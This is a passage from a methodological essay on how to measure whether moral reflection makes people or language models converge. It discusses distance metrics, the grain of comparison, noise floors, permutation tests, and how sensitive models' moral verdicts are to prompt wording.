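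Each agent considers the cases one at a time and has intuitions about whether to accept or reject some of them. When an intuition conflicts with her rule, she can change the central case or the tolerance, suppress the intuition, or put the case aside for later. She never reverses an earlier verdict. The procedure guarantees that each agent ends with a rule that fits all her verdicts.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran ten agents at a time and counted the different equilibria they reached. When the agents had little in common at the start, they reached close to ten on average. When they started from different rules, they didn't converge on even a handful. Agents who started from the same rule converged more, but they still tended to diverge as the number of cases with intuitions grew, since each conflict gave them another chance to do so.

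There are 128 possible rules, leaving aside those that accept everything or nothing. If ten agents each picked one at random, we would expect about 9.7 different rules. A count close to ten therefore means that the agents hardly ever landed on exactly the same rule, but it doesn't tell us whether their rules were similar. The number of cases on which two agents with the same tolerance disagree depends on how many features separate their central cases:

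| Features in which the centres differ | Disagreements, tolerance 0.2 | Disagreements, tolerance 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| 2 | 8 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| 3 | 12 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| 4 | 12 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| 5 | 12 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

With a tolerance of 0.4, agents with neighbouring centres disagree on 12 of the 32 cases, while agents with opposite centres disagree on all 32. Counting equilibria misses this difference, because each pair counts as two different equilibria. With a tolerance of 0.2, the difference is smaller (8 disagreements for neighbouring centres and 12 for opposite ones), because both agents reject most cases wherever their centres are.

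Counting equilibria could also mislead us about which way of reflecting brings people closer to agreement. Baumgaertner and Lassiter found that agents who usually change their tolerance reach fewer equilibria than agents who usually change their central case. They explain that an agent who keeps her centre has only four tolerances to choose from. But those tolerances can be far apart. Two agents with the same centre and tolerances of 0.2 and 0.8 disagree on 25 of the 32 cases, whereas two agents who both have a tolerance of 0.2 disagree on at most 12, however far apart their centres are. So the agents who reach fewer equilibria may disagree about more cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter don't report the average number of disagreements, so we can't tell whether that happened here.

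In an appendix, Baumgaertner and Lassiter check whether their agents ended up with nearly the same rules. They count two rules as substantially overlapping if the tolerances are equal and the centres differ in at most two features. Agents with the same starting rule overlapped more often, especially if they also met the cases in the same order, but even then most runs ended without substantial overlap. They conclude that the divergence is "not a matter of near-misses".

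This check makes the pessimistic conclusion more credible, but it has problems. It counts two rules with tolerance 0.4 and centres two features apart as overlapping, although they disagree on 12 cases. Rules with the same centre and tolerances of 0.6 and 0.8 disagree on only 5 cases, yet the check doesn't count them as overlapping. Part of the check also uses the largest difference within a group, so one stray agent can make a group look scattered even when the other nine are similar. The average share of cases on which two agents disagree would have been more informative, and easy to calculate from the same runs.

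We can compare the two sets of simulations by converting the count into a share of identical pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and with nine different equilibria only one pair matches, or about 2%, compared with 27% for Freivogel's agents. The results therefore still differ when identity is reported the same way. Some of the difference may arise because Freivogel's agents could typically reach about 22 different endpoints on a given topic, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter's had 128 possible rules. The agents also reflect differently. Freivogel's consider all the sentences at once and can revise any verdict, whereas Baumgaertner and Lassiter's cannot revise verdicts they have already given.

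### Why identity gets harder as items are added

Identity is also harder to satisfy when endpoints are more detailed. If two people agree on each item with probability q, independently of the other items, they agree on all n with probability qⁿ.

| Agreement on each item | 7 items | 20 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

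Two people who agree on 95% of questions will give identical answers to a list of 20 only 36% of the time, and almost never to a list of 100. A study with a long list will therefore find less convergence by identity than a study with a short one, even if the people in both are equally close. The normalised Hamming distance doesn't have this problem, since its expected value is 0.05 for a list of any length.

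Identity can also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose longer reflection slowly raises agreement on each item from 0.90 to 0.99. The expected Hamming distance falls by only nine percentage points, from 0.10 to 0.01, but the share of identical pairs on a 20-item list rises from 12% to 82%. Someone who recorded only identity might conclude that people suddenly start to converge after a certain amount of reflection, and look for a cause. Any measure that requires many conditions to hold at once can have this effect, including compatibility, because a single contradiction makes two endpoints incompatible.

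Real judgments aren't independent, so identical value systems are more common than the table suggests. A mean similarity of 0.57 implies that Freivogel's agents took exactly the same stance on at most 57% of the sentences, on average. If agreement on each sentence were independent at that rate, about 2% of pairs would match on all seven. At least 648 of the 7,368 pairs (9%) did. Agents who share a principle tend to agree on everything that follows from it, because the arguments connect the sentences. Without a shared principle, they may disagree about a great deal.

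Identical endpoints will probably be rare on realistic subjects. Freivogel mentions an application of reflective equilibrium to a principle of precaution that easily involves more than a hundred elements, and considers uniqueness too strict a standard for convergence. That seems right for most purposes. A hospital choosing between two advisers has no reason to care whether they agree on every question. But identical endpoints are the natural test for someone who believes that reflection, done well enough, leads everyone to the same complete moral view.

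### Language models

Nobody seems to have published a study in which researchers slightly change a language model's starting values, let it reflect, and compare the endpoints by several measures. Researchers compared verdicts and reasons in both the debates about blame and the experiment by Samway and colleagues, but they didn't start the models from slightly different values, so the results don't show whether small differences grow.

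The simulations suggest that researchers running such a study should apply every measure to the same pairs, before and after reflection, and analyse pairs with contradictory starting values separately. They should also read the pairs on which the measures disagree most. For instance, if two endpoints give the same verdicts but one model rejects the other's conclusions, the dilemmas may have missed a real disagreement, or the model may have objected only to the wording.

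## How fine should the comparison be?

After choosing a measure, a researcher still has to decide how detailed the comparison should be. Two people may agree that nurses should be kind and truthful but disagree about what a nurse should tell a particular patient. Whether their values count as close depends on the grain of the comparison, meaning how fine its distinctions are.

| What we compare | Coarse grain | Fine grain |
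|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | May nurses ever lie to patients? | May this nurse tell this patient that his brother is on the way? |
| Values | Do duties to people in general come before personal life? | Does honesty come before fairness? |
| Theories | Is the theory consequentialist? | Exactly how much more does a benefit count if it goes to someone worse off? |

In the invented example, suppose we merge welfare, honesty and fairness into one group (duties to people in general) and liberty and loyalty into another (personal life). A, B and C all rank every value in the first group above every value in the second, so they become identical. The merger also removes six of the eight dilemmas, because each of those six sets two values from the same group against each other. Only the two about the village's water remain.

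D ranks honesty and fairness above liberty and loyalty but welfare below both, so neither order of the two groups describes it. Coarse categories that suit some endpoints may therefore be useless for others, and reflection can produce endpoints that nobody anticipated when drawing up the categories.

The result also depends on which distinctions we drop. If we merge only welfare with honesty, A and B become identical while C remains different. If we merge only liberty with loyalty, A and C become identical while B remains different. Both mergers leave four categories, so they are equally coarse, but they reverse which endpoint is closer to A.

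### Differences nobody would act on

The case for a coarse comparison is that many differences have no practical importance. Suppose one person would let a patient suffer up to ten minutes of pain to avoid telling a lie, and another would allow eleven. Both could work in a hospital for their whole careers without treating a patient for whom this mattered. If we counted it as a difference in values, hardly any two people would share a value system, and few people would keep the same one from one day to the next. Very fine questions can also require more precise views than people have. Someone who has never thought about the eleventh minute will have to make up an answer, and we would then record that arbitrary answer as a disagreement.

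The case for a fine grain is that broad labels make agreement likely. Two groups of values have only two possible orders, so two people who ranked them at random would agree half the time. Five values have 120 orders, and two people who ranked those at random would agree less than 1% of the time. Real people will agree on the order of two groups more often than chance if one group sounds selfish, because nearly everyone will then put duties to people in general first. So agreement on that order is weak evidence that two endpoints are close. Disagreement is more informative, because reversing the two groups reverses six of the ten pairs among the five values.

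### Sets of commitments and single sentences

One result from Freivogel's simulations looks like strong convergence at one grain of comparison and like no convergence at another. To test some critics' complaint that reflective equilibrium could justify anything, Freivogel started agents from every possible set of commitments on each of 30 randomly generated topics. Each topic had seven sentences with three possible stances on each, which gives 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 non-empty sets. On the median topic, 870 starting sets led to a full equilibrium, but the agents ended with only about 22 different sets of commitments, roughly one for every 40 starting sets.

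Comparing single sentences gives a very different result. For each of the seven sentences on all 30 topics, some agents ended up accepting the sentence and others ended up accepting its negation. So if people may start from any position, this kind of reflection doesn't rule out any claim.

Neither result measures how much the agents disagree. Twenty-two endpoints are few compared with 870 starting sets, but they leave plenty of room for disagreement. If ten agents were each equally likely to reach any of the 22 endpoints, we would expect them to reach about eight different ones. That is not much better than the near-total divergence Baumgaertner and Lassiter found by counting. Part of the reduction is also guaranteed, because most of the 2,186 starting sets can't be full equilibria.

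The result for sentences is just as easy to overrate, because one unusual agent can produce it. If 869 starting sets led to accepting a sentence and one led to rejecting it, the sentence would count as open. Two endpoints that contradict each other on all seven sentences would make every sentence count as open, even if the other 20 endpoints were nearly alike. Reporting the share of starting sets that led to acceptance, rejection or silence on each sentence would be more informative. It would distinguish a sentence that agents accept from 95% of starting sets, which is nearly settled, from one that divides them evenly.

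The starting sets in these simulations were also as different as possible. For runs that begin almost alike, a more relevant test is to start repeatedly from a single set and let the model break ties at random. Only 8 of 30,879 starting sets led to endpoints that together included all seven sentences and their negations. This is reassuring, although reruns from the other sets could still contradict each other on several sentences.

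Freivogel doesn't think the result for sentences discredits the method. People who reflect and end up far apart should suspect that some of them haven't finished reflecting, and think again. The simulated agents couldn't do this because they never learned what the others had concluded. Whether learning this would bring them together or drive them further apart is an open question.

### How similar is "similar"?

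A researcher also chooses how fine the comparison is when she sets a threshold for calling two endpoints similar. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) applied several thresholds to the same data. The study tested 39 language models, all now old, in October 2024. Each model rated five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. Then, in each of 160 rounds, it had to pick one of 100 ready-made sets of five ratings. The options forced it to trade one rating against another, so its choices showed which ratings it gave the most weight.

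Seven models chose consistently enough to rule out random choice at the 5% level. Seror measured the similarity between them as follows.

1. Draw 20 rounds from each of the seven models.
2. Sort the models into groups, so that a single set of preferences could roughly explain all the choices within a group.
3. Repeat this 500 times, and record how often each pair of models lands in the same group.

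The pairs were in the same group between 24% and 48% of the time, with an average of 30%. Seror then linked every pair above a threshold. The link counts below follow from Seror's description of the networks.

| Threshold | Linked pairs, out of 21 | Models without links |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15 | Llama 3.2 1B |
| 30% | 12 | Llama 3.2 1B |
| 35% | 5 | Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 70B |

Seror concludes that the models share a core of moral reasoning but vary in meaningful ways. The first row looks like a shared core and the last looks like variation, but both come from the same 21 numbers. A threshold of 20% would have linked every pair, and one of 50% would have linked none. Seror treats 30% as a natural benchmark because it is the average, but unless all pairs are equally similar, some will be above average and others below. To judge whether 25% indicates a shared core, we would need to know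 how often models that choose at random are placed in the same group.

The second step of the procedure can also be finer or coarser, depending on how closely someone decides the preferences must fit the models' choices. Seror's setting runs from 0, which puts all models together, to 1, which requires a perfect fit. The study used 0.333, the lowest consistency score among the seven models. Two models in the same group may make very different choices that still fit one set of preferences, because the choices came from different rounds with different options.

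Seror also estimated each model's ideal rating for each statement. These ranged only from 2.2 to 3.06 across the seven models. If we divide the scale into thirds, every ideal rating falls in the middle third, so all the models look neutral. If we divide it in half, a GPT-4 model with an ideal rating of 3.05 counts as agreeing that withholding the truth is acceptable, while Llama 3.2 1B, at 2.2, counts as disagreeing. Using fewer categories can therefore turn agreement into disagreement. This can't happen if we make the coarser categories by merging the finer ones, but merging thirds can't produce halves.

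### When two moral theories count as one

Philosophers disagree about what constitutes a moral theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) points out, and they have no settled way of counting moral theories. Asking whether two endpoints hold the same moral theory may therefore not avoid arbitrary thresholds.

The problem of counting came up in a debate about what people should do when they are unsure which moral theory is true. One proposal, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory one considers most probable. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) object that what this proposal recommends depends on how we divide up the theories. In their example, Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She gives 60% probability to utilitarianism, which requires her to kill, and 40% to a theory that forbids it. My Favourite Theory therefore requires her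 to kill. Then she learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different forms, and gives each of them 30%. The theory that forbids killing is now the most probable one, although Sophie is as confident as before that killing is right.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman responded in 2014 that two theories are versions of the same one if and only if you are certain you will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. Gustafsson calls this the Principle of Fine-Grained Individuation in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022). Under this principle, the reasons behind a prescription don't matter, so a theory and its consequentialised version would count as one.

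MacAskill and colleagues reply that the rule divides theories too finely. Suppose Tracy is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know how much more, so she gives a probability of 1% to each of 98 versions, which disagree only in very rare cases, and the remaining 2% to utilitarianism. She has to choose between a larger total benefit and a slightly smaller one that is shared more equally. All 98 versions favour the more equal distribution, but utilitarianism is her favourite theory because each version of prioritarianism has only 1%.

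Gustafsson answers that this objection must rest on one of two assumptions. The first is that Tracy should do whatever is most probably right, but that rule can lead someone through a cycle of choices that leaves her worse off. The second is that the 98 versions belong together, but then there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. Gustafsson now rejects My Favourite Theory on other grounds, because it can require a plan that is worse than some alternative according to every theory the person takes seriously.

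Given this answer, the objection doesn't defeat My Favourite Theory, but we still need a way to group theories. Gustafsson mentions Christian Tarsney's proposal to combine theories as far as their contents allow us to compare what they value. This would presumably put the 98 versions in one group. But utilitarianism also values people's welfare, so it might join the same group, and we would lose the distinction that Tracy's choice depends on.

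The same arithmetic affects claims about convergence. Suppose 98 of 100 reflection runs each end in a different version of prioritarianism, and the other two end in the same version of utilitarianism. By the fine-grained rule, there are 99 different endpoints, and the utilitarian one is the most common. If we group the versions of prioritarianism, 98% of the runs converged and utilitarianism is a rare exception.

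Replacing "certain" with "nearly certain" in the rule would group many of the versions, but like any threshold, it would allow chains in which neighbours are similar and the ends are not. A prioritarian who gives the worse off almost no extra weight is nearly a utilitarian. We can raise that weight a little at a time until we reach someone who would give up any benefit to the rich for a tiny benefit to the poor. With distances, we can report that neighbouring versions disagree about one case in a thousand and the two ends of the chain disagree about most cases.

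### Counting disagreements in another vocabulary

But a count of disagreements depends on how we describe what people disagree about. The philosopher David Miller argued this in the 1970s against attempts to measure how close a false theory is to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his argument with a weather example. Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of cold, rainy and windy weather has one error, while a forecast of cold, dry and still weather has three.

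Now we describe the same weather in different terms. The weather is "minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither.

| | Hot? Rainy? Windy? | Errors | Hot? Minnesotan? Arizonan? | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | yes, yes, yes | | yes, yes, yes | |
| Cold, rainy and windy | no, yes, yes | 1 | no, no, no | 3 |
| Cold, dry and still | no, no, no | 3 | no, yes, yes | 1 |

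The two forecasts have swapped places. We can't dismiss the new terms just because we defined them using the old ones, since we could equally well define the old ones using the new. For example, weather is rainy exactly when it is both hot and minnesotan or neither.

The new description loses no information, because each of the eight possible kinds of weather still has its own description, but it changes which kinds differ by a single answer. Identity therefore doesn't depend on the vocabulary, and neither does compatibility, because contradictory statements still contradict each other after translation. The Hamming distance does depend on the vocabulary, and so does the shortest-path distance of Duddy and Piggins, because it also starts from a list of questions.

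Everyday moral language contains terms that work like "Minnesotan". Suppose three endpoints differ over who may lie to a dying patient. The lenient one permits everyone to lie, the strict one permits nobody, and the mixed one permits nurses and relatives but not doctors. We can ask whether doctors may lie, whether nurses may, and whether relatives may. Or we can ask whether doctors may lie, whether the same rule applies to nurses as to doctors, and whether it applies to relatives.

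| Pair | Disagreements about who may lie | Disagreements about doctors and equal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient and mixed | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lenient and strict | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

"The same rule applies to both" means that one may lie if and only if the other may, so it has the same form as "minnesotan". Yet many people would consider whether it holds to be one of the most important questions in ethics. To them, the lenient and strict endpoints agree that everyone is subject to the same rule and differ only about what that rule is.

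### Choosing a vocabulary

The most direct reply to Miller is that some terms are better than others. "Hot" and "rainy" pick out real features of the world, while "minnesotan" lumps together hot, rainy weather and cold, dry weather. Some philosophers think that science gradually discovers which features are fundamental, and we could count errors using the terms for those features.

We may not know which terms are the right ones. Suppose we learn only that it is raining. In the ordinary vocabulary, this shows that "cold, rainy and windy" is closer to the truth than "cold, dry and windy", whatever else turns out to be true. It doesn't show this in the other vocabulary, where the first forecast makes three errors and the second makes two if the weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we might find evidence about which features are real,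 perhaps from the part they play in causes and effects. It is hard to see what the corresponding evidence would be for "may lie" and "same rule". The endpoints may also differ on which of these is more basic, so a researcher who chose one endpoint's vocabulary would be taking a side on that question.

The philosopher Pavel Tichý instead denied that the two vocabularies say the same thing. On this view, a possibility's identity depends partly on its relations to other possibilities, including which ones lie next to it. The two vocabularies arrange the possibilities differently, so they describe different possibilities, and each count is correct for its own set. This removes the contradiction, but it means that two people who looked out of the same window could no longer compare their forecasts unless they used the same terms. That would be especially awkward for value systems, because people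 often acquire new moral concepts as they reflect, and we might then be unable to say how far someone had moved from her starting values.

For practical comparisons, we can usually choose the level of detail based on the purpose. Suppose that out of every 100 conversations with dying patients, doctors have 20, nurses have 50 and relatives have 30. The lenient and mixed endpoints would differ on 20 of these conversations, while the lenient and strict endpoints would differ on all 100. These figures are the same in both vocabularies because we are counting conversations instead of answers to questions. Measures of regret have the same advantage if we define the losses by what happens to people.

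Another purpose might favour the other order. A committee that wants one rule for everyone can move from the lenient code to the strict one by changing "may" to "may not", but adopting the mixed code would mean giving up a single rule. The committee and the hospital don't contradict each other, since the committee is asking how hard it would be to agree on a code and the hospital is asking what patients will hear. But if someone asks how close two complete moral views are, with no use in mind, there may be no reason to prefer either vocabulary, and then I don't think the question has a single answer.

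### Reporting several grains

A researcher can make her choice of grain visible by reporting the distance at several grains. The numbers of disagreements for the three invented endpoints are as follows.

| Grain | A–B | A–C | B–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of values | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Welfare merged with honesty | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Liberty merged with loyalty | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
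| All five values | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Original eight dilemmas | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Reading down a column shows where two value systems disagree. A and B become identical once we merge welfare with honesty, so they disagree only about those two values. Reading down a column also shows how much a conclusion depends on the fineness of the comparison. For example, A is closer to C than to B in only two of the five rows.

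The table gives counts because merging values changes normalised distances, much as adding easy questions does. When we merge welfare with honesty, the distance between A and C rises from 0.10 to 0.17, although they still differ on one pair.

If a conclusion holds at only one grain, its value depends on the reason for choosing that grain. A hospital that needs to know what its advisers will say about individual patients should compare them on individual cases, even if they look identical at a coarser grain. Without such a reason, the conclusion may reflect the categories more than the endpoints. The researcher should also choose her grains before she sees the results. There are 52 ways to group five values, so someone who tries enough of them can probably find one that makes her endpoints agree.

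To claim that reflection brings people together, she needs the figures from before and after reflection at each grain. Suppose two people rate how wrong the nurse's lie is from 1 to 7, where 5 or more means that it is wrong. They start at 4 and 5, and after reflection they are at 5 and 7. Their verdicts have converged, because at first only one of them thought the lie was wrong and now both do. But their ratings are now two points apart instead of one. The verdicts are enough if the hospital only has to decide whether to forbid the lie, but the wider gap in ratings matters if it also has to decide how severely to punish a nurse who tells one.

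## How much of a measured distance comes from the instrument?

When someone rates an act 4 today and 5 next week, she may have changed her mind, or she may just answer inconsistently. A distance between two endpoints is ambiguous in the same way, because we see only answers to questions. The wording of the questions, their order, the scoring of the replies and the choice of formula can each create distance or hide it.

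### Finding the noise floor

A researcher can estimate how much distance arises without any difference in starting values by repeating the measurement and the reflection. Putting the same probe dilemmas to one endpoint twice shows how much the readings vary. Rerunning the reflection from identical starting values and comparing the endpoints shows the combined effect of that variation and any randomness in the reflection.

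Suppose a language model reflects five times from starting values S and five times from slightly different values T. Two readings of the same endpoint differ on 6% of verdicts on average. Endpoints with the same starting values differ on 10%, and endpoints with different starting values differ on 14%. If a researcher reported only the 14%, readers would attribute all of it to the difference in starting values.

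For verdicts, she can subtract the noise. Suppose runs from S give the verdict "permissible" on some probe with probability p, and runs from T with probability q. Two runs from S disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), two runs from T with probability 2q(1 − q), and a run from S and a run from T with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The third probability minus the average of the first two is exactly (p − q)². The excess of 0.04 therefore estimates the average of (p − q)² over the probes. It could mean that 4 probes in 100 reversed completely, or that 16 in 100 went from always getting the same verdict to getting it half the time. The same reasoning separates luck in reflection from variation in the readings.

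| Source | Contribution to the distance |
|---|---|
| Reading an endpoint twice | 0.06 |
| Luck during reflection | 0.04 |
| Different starting values | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.14 |

This subtraction fails for some measures, such as ordinary Euclidean distance, but comparing distances within starting points to distances between them always makes sense.

The noise floor has to be calculated the same way as the distance. For example, in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models, all now old, who was at fault in 2,939 everyday conflicts from an online forum, repeating the question three times for each conflict. GPT-4.1's three verdicts did not all match in 3.9% of conflicts, and DeepSeek V3's did not in 13.4%. The average across the four models was 8.3%. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which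 the researchers consider largely within the noise.

The test of trivial edits compared one answer to each edited conflict with the majority of the three original answers. The comparable noise floor is how often one more answer to the unedited text would differ from that majority. If a conflict has two plausible verdicts, this would happen only a third to two thirds as often as the three original answers fail to match, because three answers have more chances to disagree than one. The noise floor is therefore about 3% to 6%, and trivial edits probably have a small effect.

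A noise floor near zero can also mislead, because a model can repeat an answer every time and still reverse it when someone rewords the question. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, put 225 questions to 20 models at least 30 times each. They set temperature, which controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, to 0, and the typical model repeated its answer about 99.5% of the time. They calculated that the thousands of answers from a typical model carried about as much information as 227 independent ones.

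### Testing whether the difference is luck

The ten endpoints in the example form 20 pairs with the same start and 25 with different starts. The two groups' average distances, 0.10 and 0.14, would probably differ a little even if the starting values had no effect. A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap this large.

1. Label each endpoint S or T according to where its run began, and calculate the gap: 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04.
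2. Shuffle the labels, so that five random endpoints are now called S and the other five T. If the starting values made no difference, this labelling was as likely as the real one.
3. Calculate the gap again. The 45 distances haven't changed, but different ones now count as within and between.
4. Repeat this for all 126 ways of dividing ten endpoints into two groups of five.
5. Count the divisions with a gap of at least 0.04, including the real one. If there are five, the p-value is 5/126, or about 0.04, so luck would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time.

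We shuffle endpoints instead of distances because each endpoint belongs to nine pairs, so one unusual endpoint can raise nine distances. A standard test that treated the 45 distances as independent would give p-values that are far too small. With only three runs from each start, there are ten ways to divide the six endpoints into two groups of three, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1.

A large p-value doesn't show that two groups are the same. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 language models were less varied in their medical values than 25 physicians. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between two members of a group was 0.100 for the models and 0.114 for the physicians. When the researchers shuffled all 37 between groups of 12 and 25, the difference was at least this large 69% of the time. But their 95% interval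 for the difference (models minus physicians) ran from −0.064 to 0.040, so the models could be less than half as varied as the physicians. The researchers therefore don't claim that the groups are equally varied.

The test also assumes that the two groups of runs differ only in their starting values. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked the same version of GPT-4o the same trolley question on two days in March 2026, nine days apart. The share of "yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the software around the model. If a researcher ran everything from S in one week and everything from T in the next, a change like this could look like a difference in values. She should alternate between runs from S and runs from T.

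### Agreement by chance

Suppose two endpoints each answer "permissible" on 90% of probes, but there is no connection between which probes they single out. They will both say "permissible" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of probes and both withhold it on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they will agree on 82%. If we then find that two such endpoints agree on 85%, that is barely more than chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieve:

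κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. If both endpoints had answered "permissible" half the time, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 85% would have given a κ of 0.70. So 85% agreement can be strong or weak evidence that two endpoints single out the same cases, depending on the level of chance agreement.

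Kappa can count agreement that comes from a shared value as chance. For example, two endpoints may both permit nearly everything because they both think people should mostly be left alone. A hospital that wants to know how often two advisers will say the same thing should use the raw 85%. Kappa is more useful for finding out whether the advisers make exceptions in the same cases.

Kappa also can't reach 1 when two endpoints permit different shares of acts. If one permits 90% of acts and the other 70%, they can agree on at most 80%, and kappa can't exceed 0.41. The distance 1 − κ doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality either. Suppose that out of ten acts x permits only the first, z permits only the second, and y permits both. Then the distance from y to each of the others is 0.38, but the distance between x and z is 1.11.

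Rankings can also agree by chance. The expected value of Kendall's W for m random rankings is 1/m, so a W of 0.5 is well above chance for seven rankings but is only the average expected by chance for two.

### Where distances stop growing

Two unrelated lists of yes-or-no verdicts, each evenly split, differ on half the probes on average. Once two endpoints have drifted this far apart, further drift doesn't increase the distance. If two endpoints start out identical and one of them reverses a random 5% of its verdicts in each round of reflection, their expected Hamming distance after k rounds is ½(1 − 0.9ᵏ).

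| Rounds | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected distance | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The second twenty rounds contain as many reversals as the first twenty but add only 0.05 to the distance, because many of the later reversals undo earlier ones. The distance can go above 0.5 only if the endpoints systematically oppose each other.

This ceiling can distort conclusions about whether small differences grow. Random drift can increase a starting distance of 0.05 at most tenfold, but it can at most double a starting distance of 0.25. A researcher comparing the two would find that the smaller difference grew by a larger factor, even if reflection affected both pairs in the same way.

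The ceiling is much lower when answers are lopsided. Two unrelated endpoints that each permit 90% of acts differ on only 18% of probes, so a seemingly small distance of 0.15 is 83% of the ceiling. Dividing the distance by this ceiling gives 1 − κ.

The formula above can estimate how many rounds of drift produced a given distance, but near the ceiling a small error in the measured distance changes the estimate a lot. A distance of 0.47 implies about 27 rounds, and 0.49 implies about 37. It's better to measure the endpoints several times along the way, while the distance is still well below the ceiling.

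### Asking the same thing differently

Himmelreich checked an earlier study's finding that a model trained to reason before answering was more utilitarian than GPT-4o. The original prompt contained only a statement that the model knew the trolley problem, the question "Should I pull the lever?" and an instruction to answer yes or no. Himmelreich tried this prompt and three variations on four OpenAI models, none of them recent, with 100 answers each. The table gives the percentage of answers in favor of pulling the lever, the utilitarian choice.

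| Version of the question | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 100 | 86 | 100 |
| "No or yes" instead of "yes or no" | 14 | 88 | 94 | 100 |
| Scenario described | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| "Is it morally permissible?" | 99 | 100 | 97 | 100 |

The largest gap between models fell from 86 percentage points to 3. On the original question, GPT-4o had refused or given no clear answer 69% of the time, rather than taking the opposite side. If we left those replies out, its share of "yes" would be 45%, so how we treat missing answers also changes the distance considerably.

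"Should I?" and "is it permissible?" are different questions. That difference isn't enough to defend the original result, because describing the scenario had the same effect on GPT-4o while leaving "should I?" in place. But it matters in the footbridge case, where GPT-4o-mini called pushing the man permissible in 92% of answers and recommended it in at most 7%. Those answers are consistent, since an act can be permissible without being recommended. Better wording can also move models further apart. On the original footbridge question, GPT-4o never recommended pushing and o3-mini did so 2% of the time. When the scenario was described, GPT-4o still never recommended it, but o3-mini did so 71% of the time.

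Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied both the text of their forum conflicts and the way they asked for a verdict.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Trivial edits | 7.5% |
| Added remarks that might sway the judge | 10.8% |
| Another narrative point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the conflict | 55.0% |

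On average, two models disagreed on 29% of the original conflicts. So moving the instructions to another part of the prompt changed a model's verdicts nearly as often as switching models did.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the instructions. The last three rows come from 100 conflicts chosen to include equal numbers of four verdicts. This underrepresents the verdict that the other party was at fault, which made up over half of the full collection and which models changed least often. The 55% also includes errors by another model that sorted free-form advice into verdicts. Two people who did this sorting agreed on only 66% of replies, though they agreed on 89% when they only had to decide whether the narrator was at fault. Some of the added remarks, such as an admission that the narrator had done this before, are also evidence that a sensible judge should consider.

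*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, June 2026) studied longer exchanges with newer models. A simulated user asked for advice on 200 dilemmas, offering one consideration for an action and one against it in each. The researchers varied how the user presented these considerations, which produced 48,000 conversations with four models. One of the four, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also rated the final advice in every conversation from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do).

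- Reversing the order of the considerations changed whether a model recommended the action in 13% to 22% of cases.
- Presenting them over two messages instead of one changed the recommendation in 10% to 24% of cases.
- Stating the user's own view moved the advice towards it by up to 6.5% of the scale on average. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift.
- Irrelevant talk about the weather had no effect.

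No model met all the standards, but Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation with a single random seed at temperature 0, so we don't know how many recommendations would have changed on a rerun. Chance can't explain all the failures, because the models leaned towards whichever consideration came last when they were given in separate messages.

Such an order effect is a measurement error if it changes the answers an endpoint gives when we question it. Putting each dilemma briefly to a fresh copy of the endpoint, as we suggested for judging acceptance, reduces this risk. But if the order of arguments changes where a reflection run ends, the endpoints really differ, and we want to detect that.

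### Stable rankings and unstable places

A change of wording that affects every model equally alters their scores but not their order. Didenko and colleagues therefore tested whether the order holds under different conditions. Each of their scenarios offers two legitimate options, one closer to obedience or religious tradition and the other to personal freedom or secular values. They ranked the models by how often each chose the freer or more secular option. They tested all 20 models in four roles (advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing for someone, and judging someone's behaviour) and on seven themes, such as family and work. They also tested 11 of the models in Russian and at another temperature.

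| What varied | W expected by chance | W, obedience or freedom | W, religious or secular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Theme | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Language | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Temperature | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

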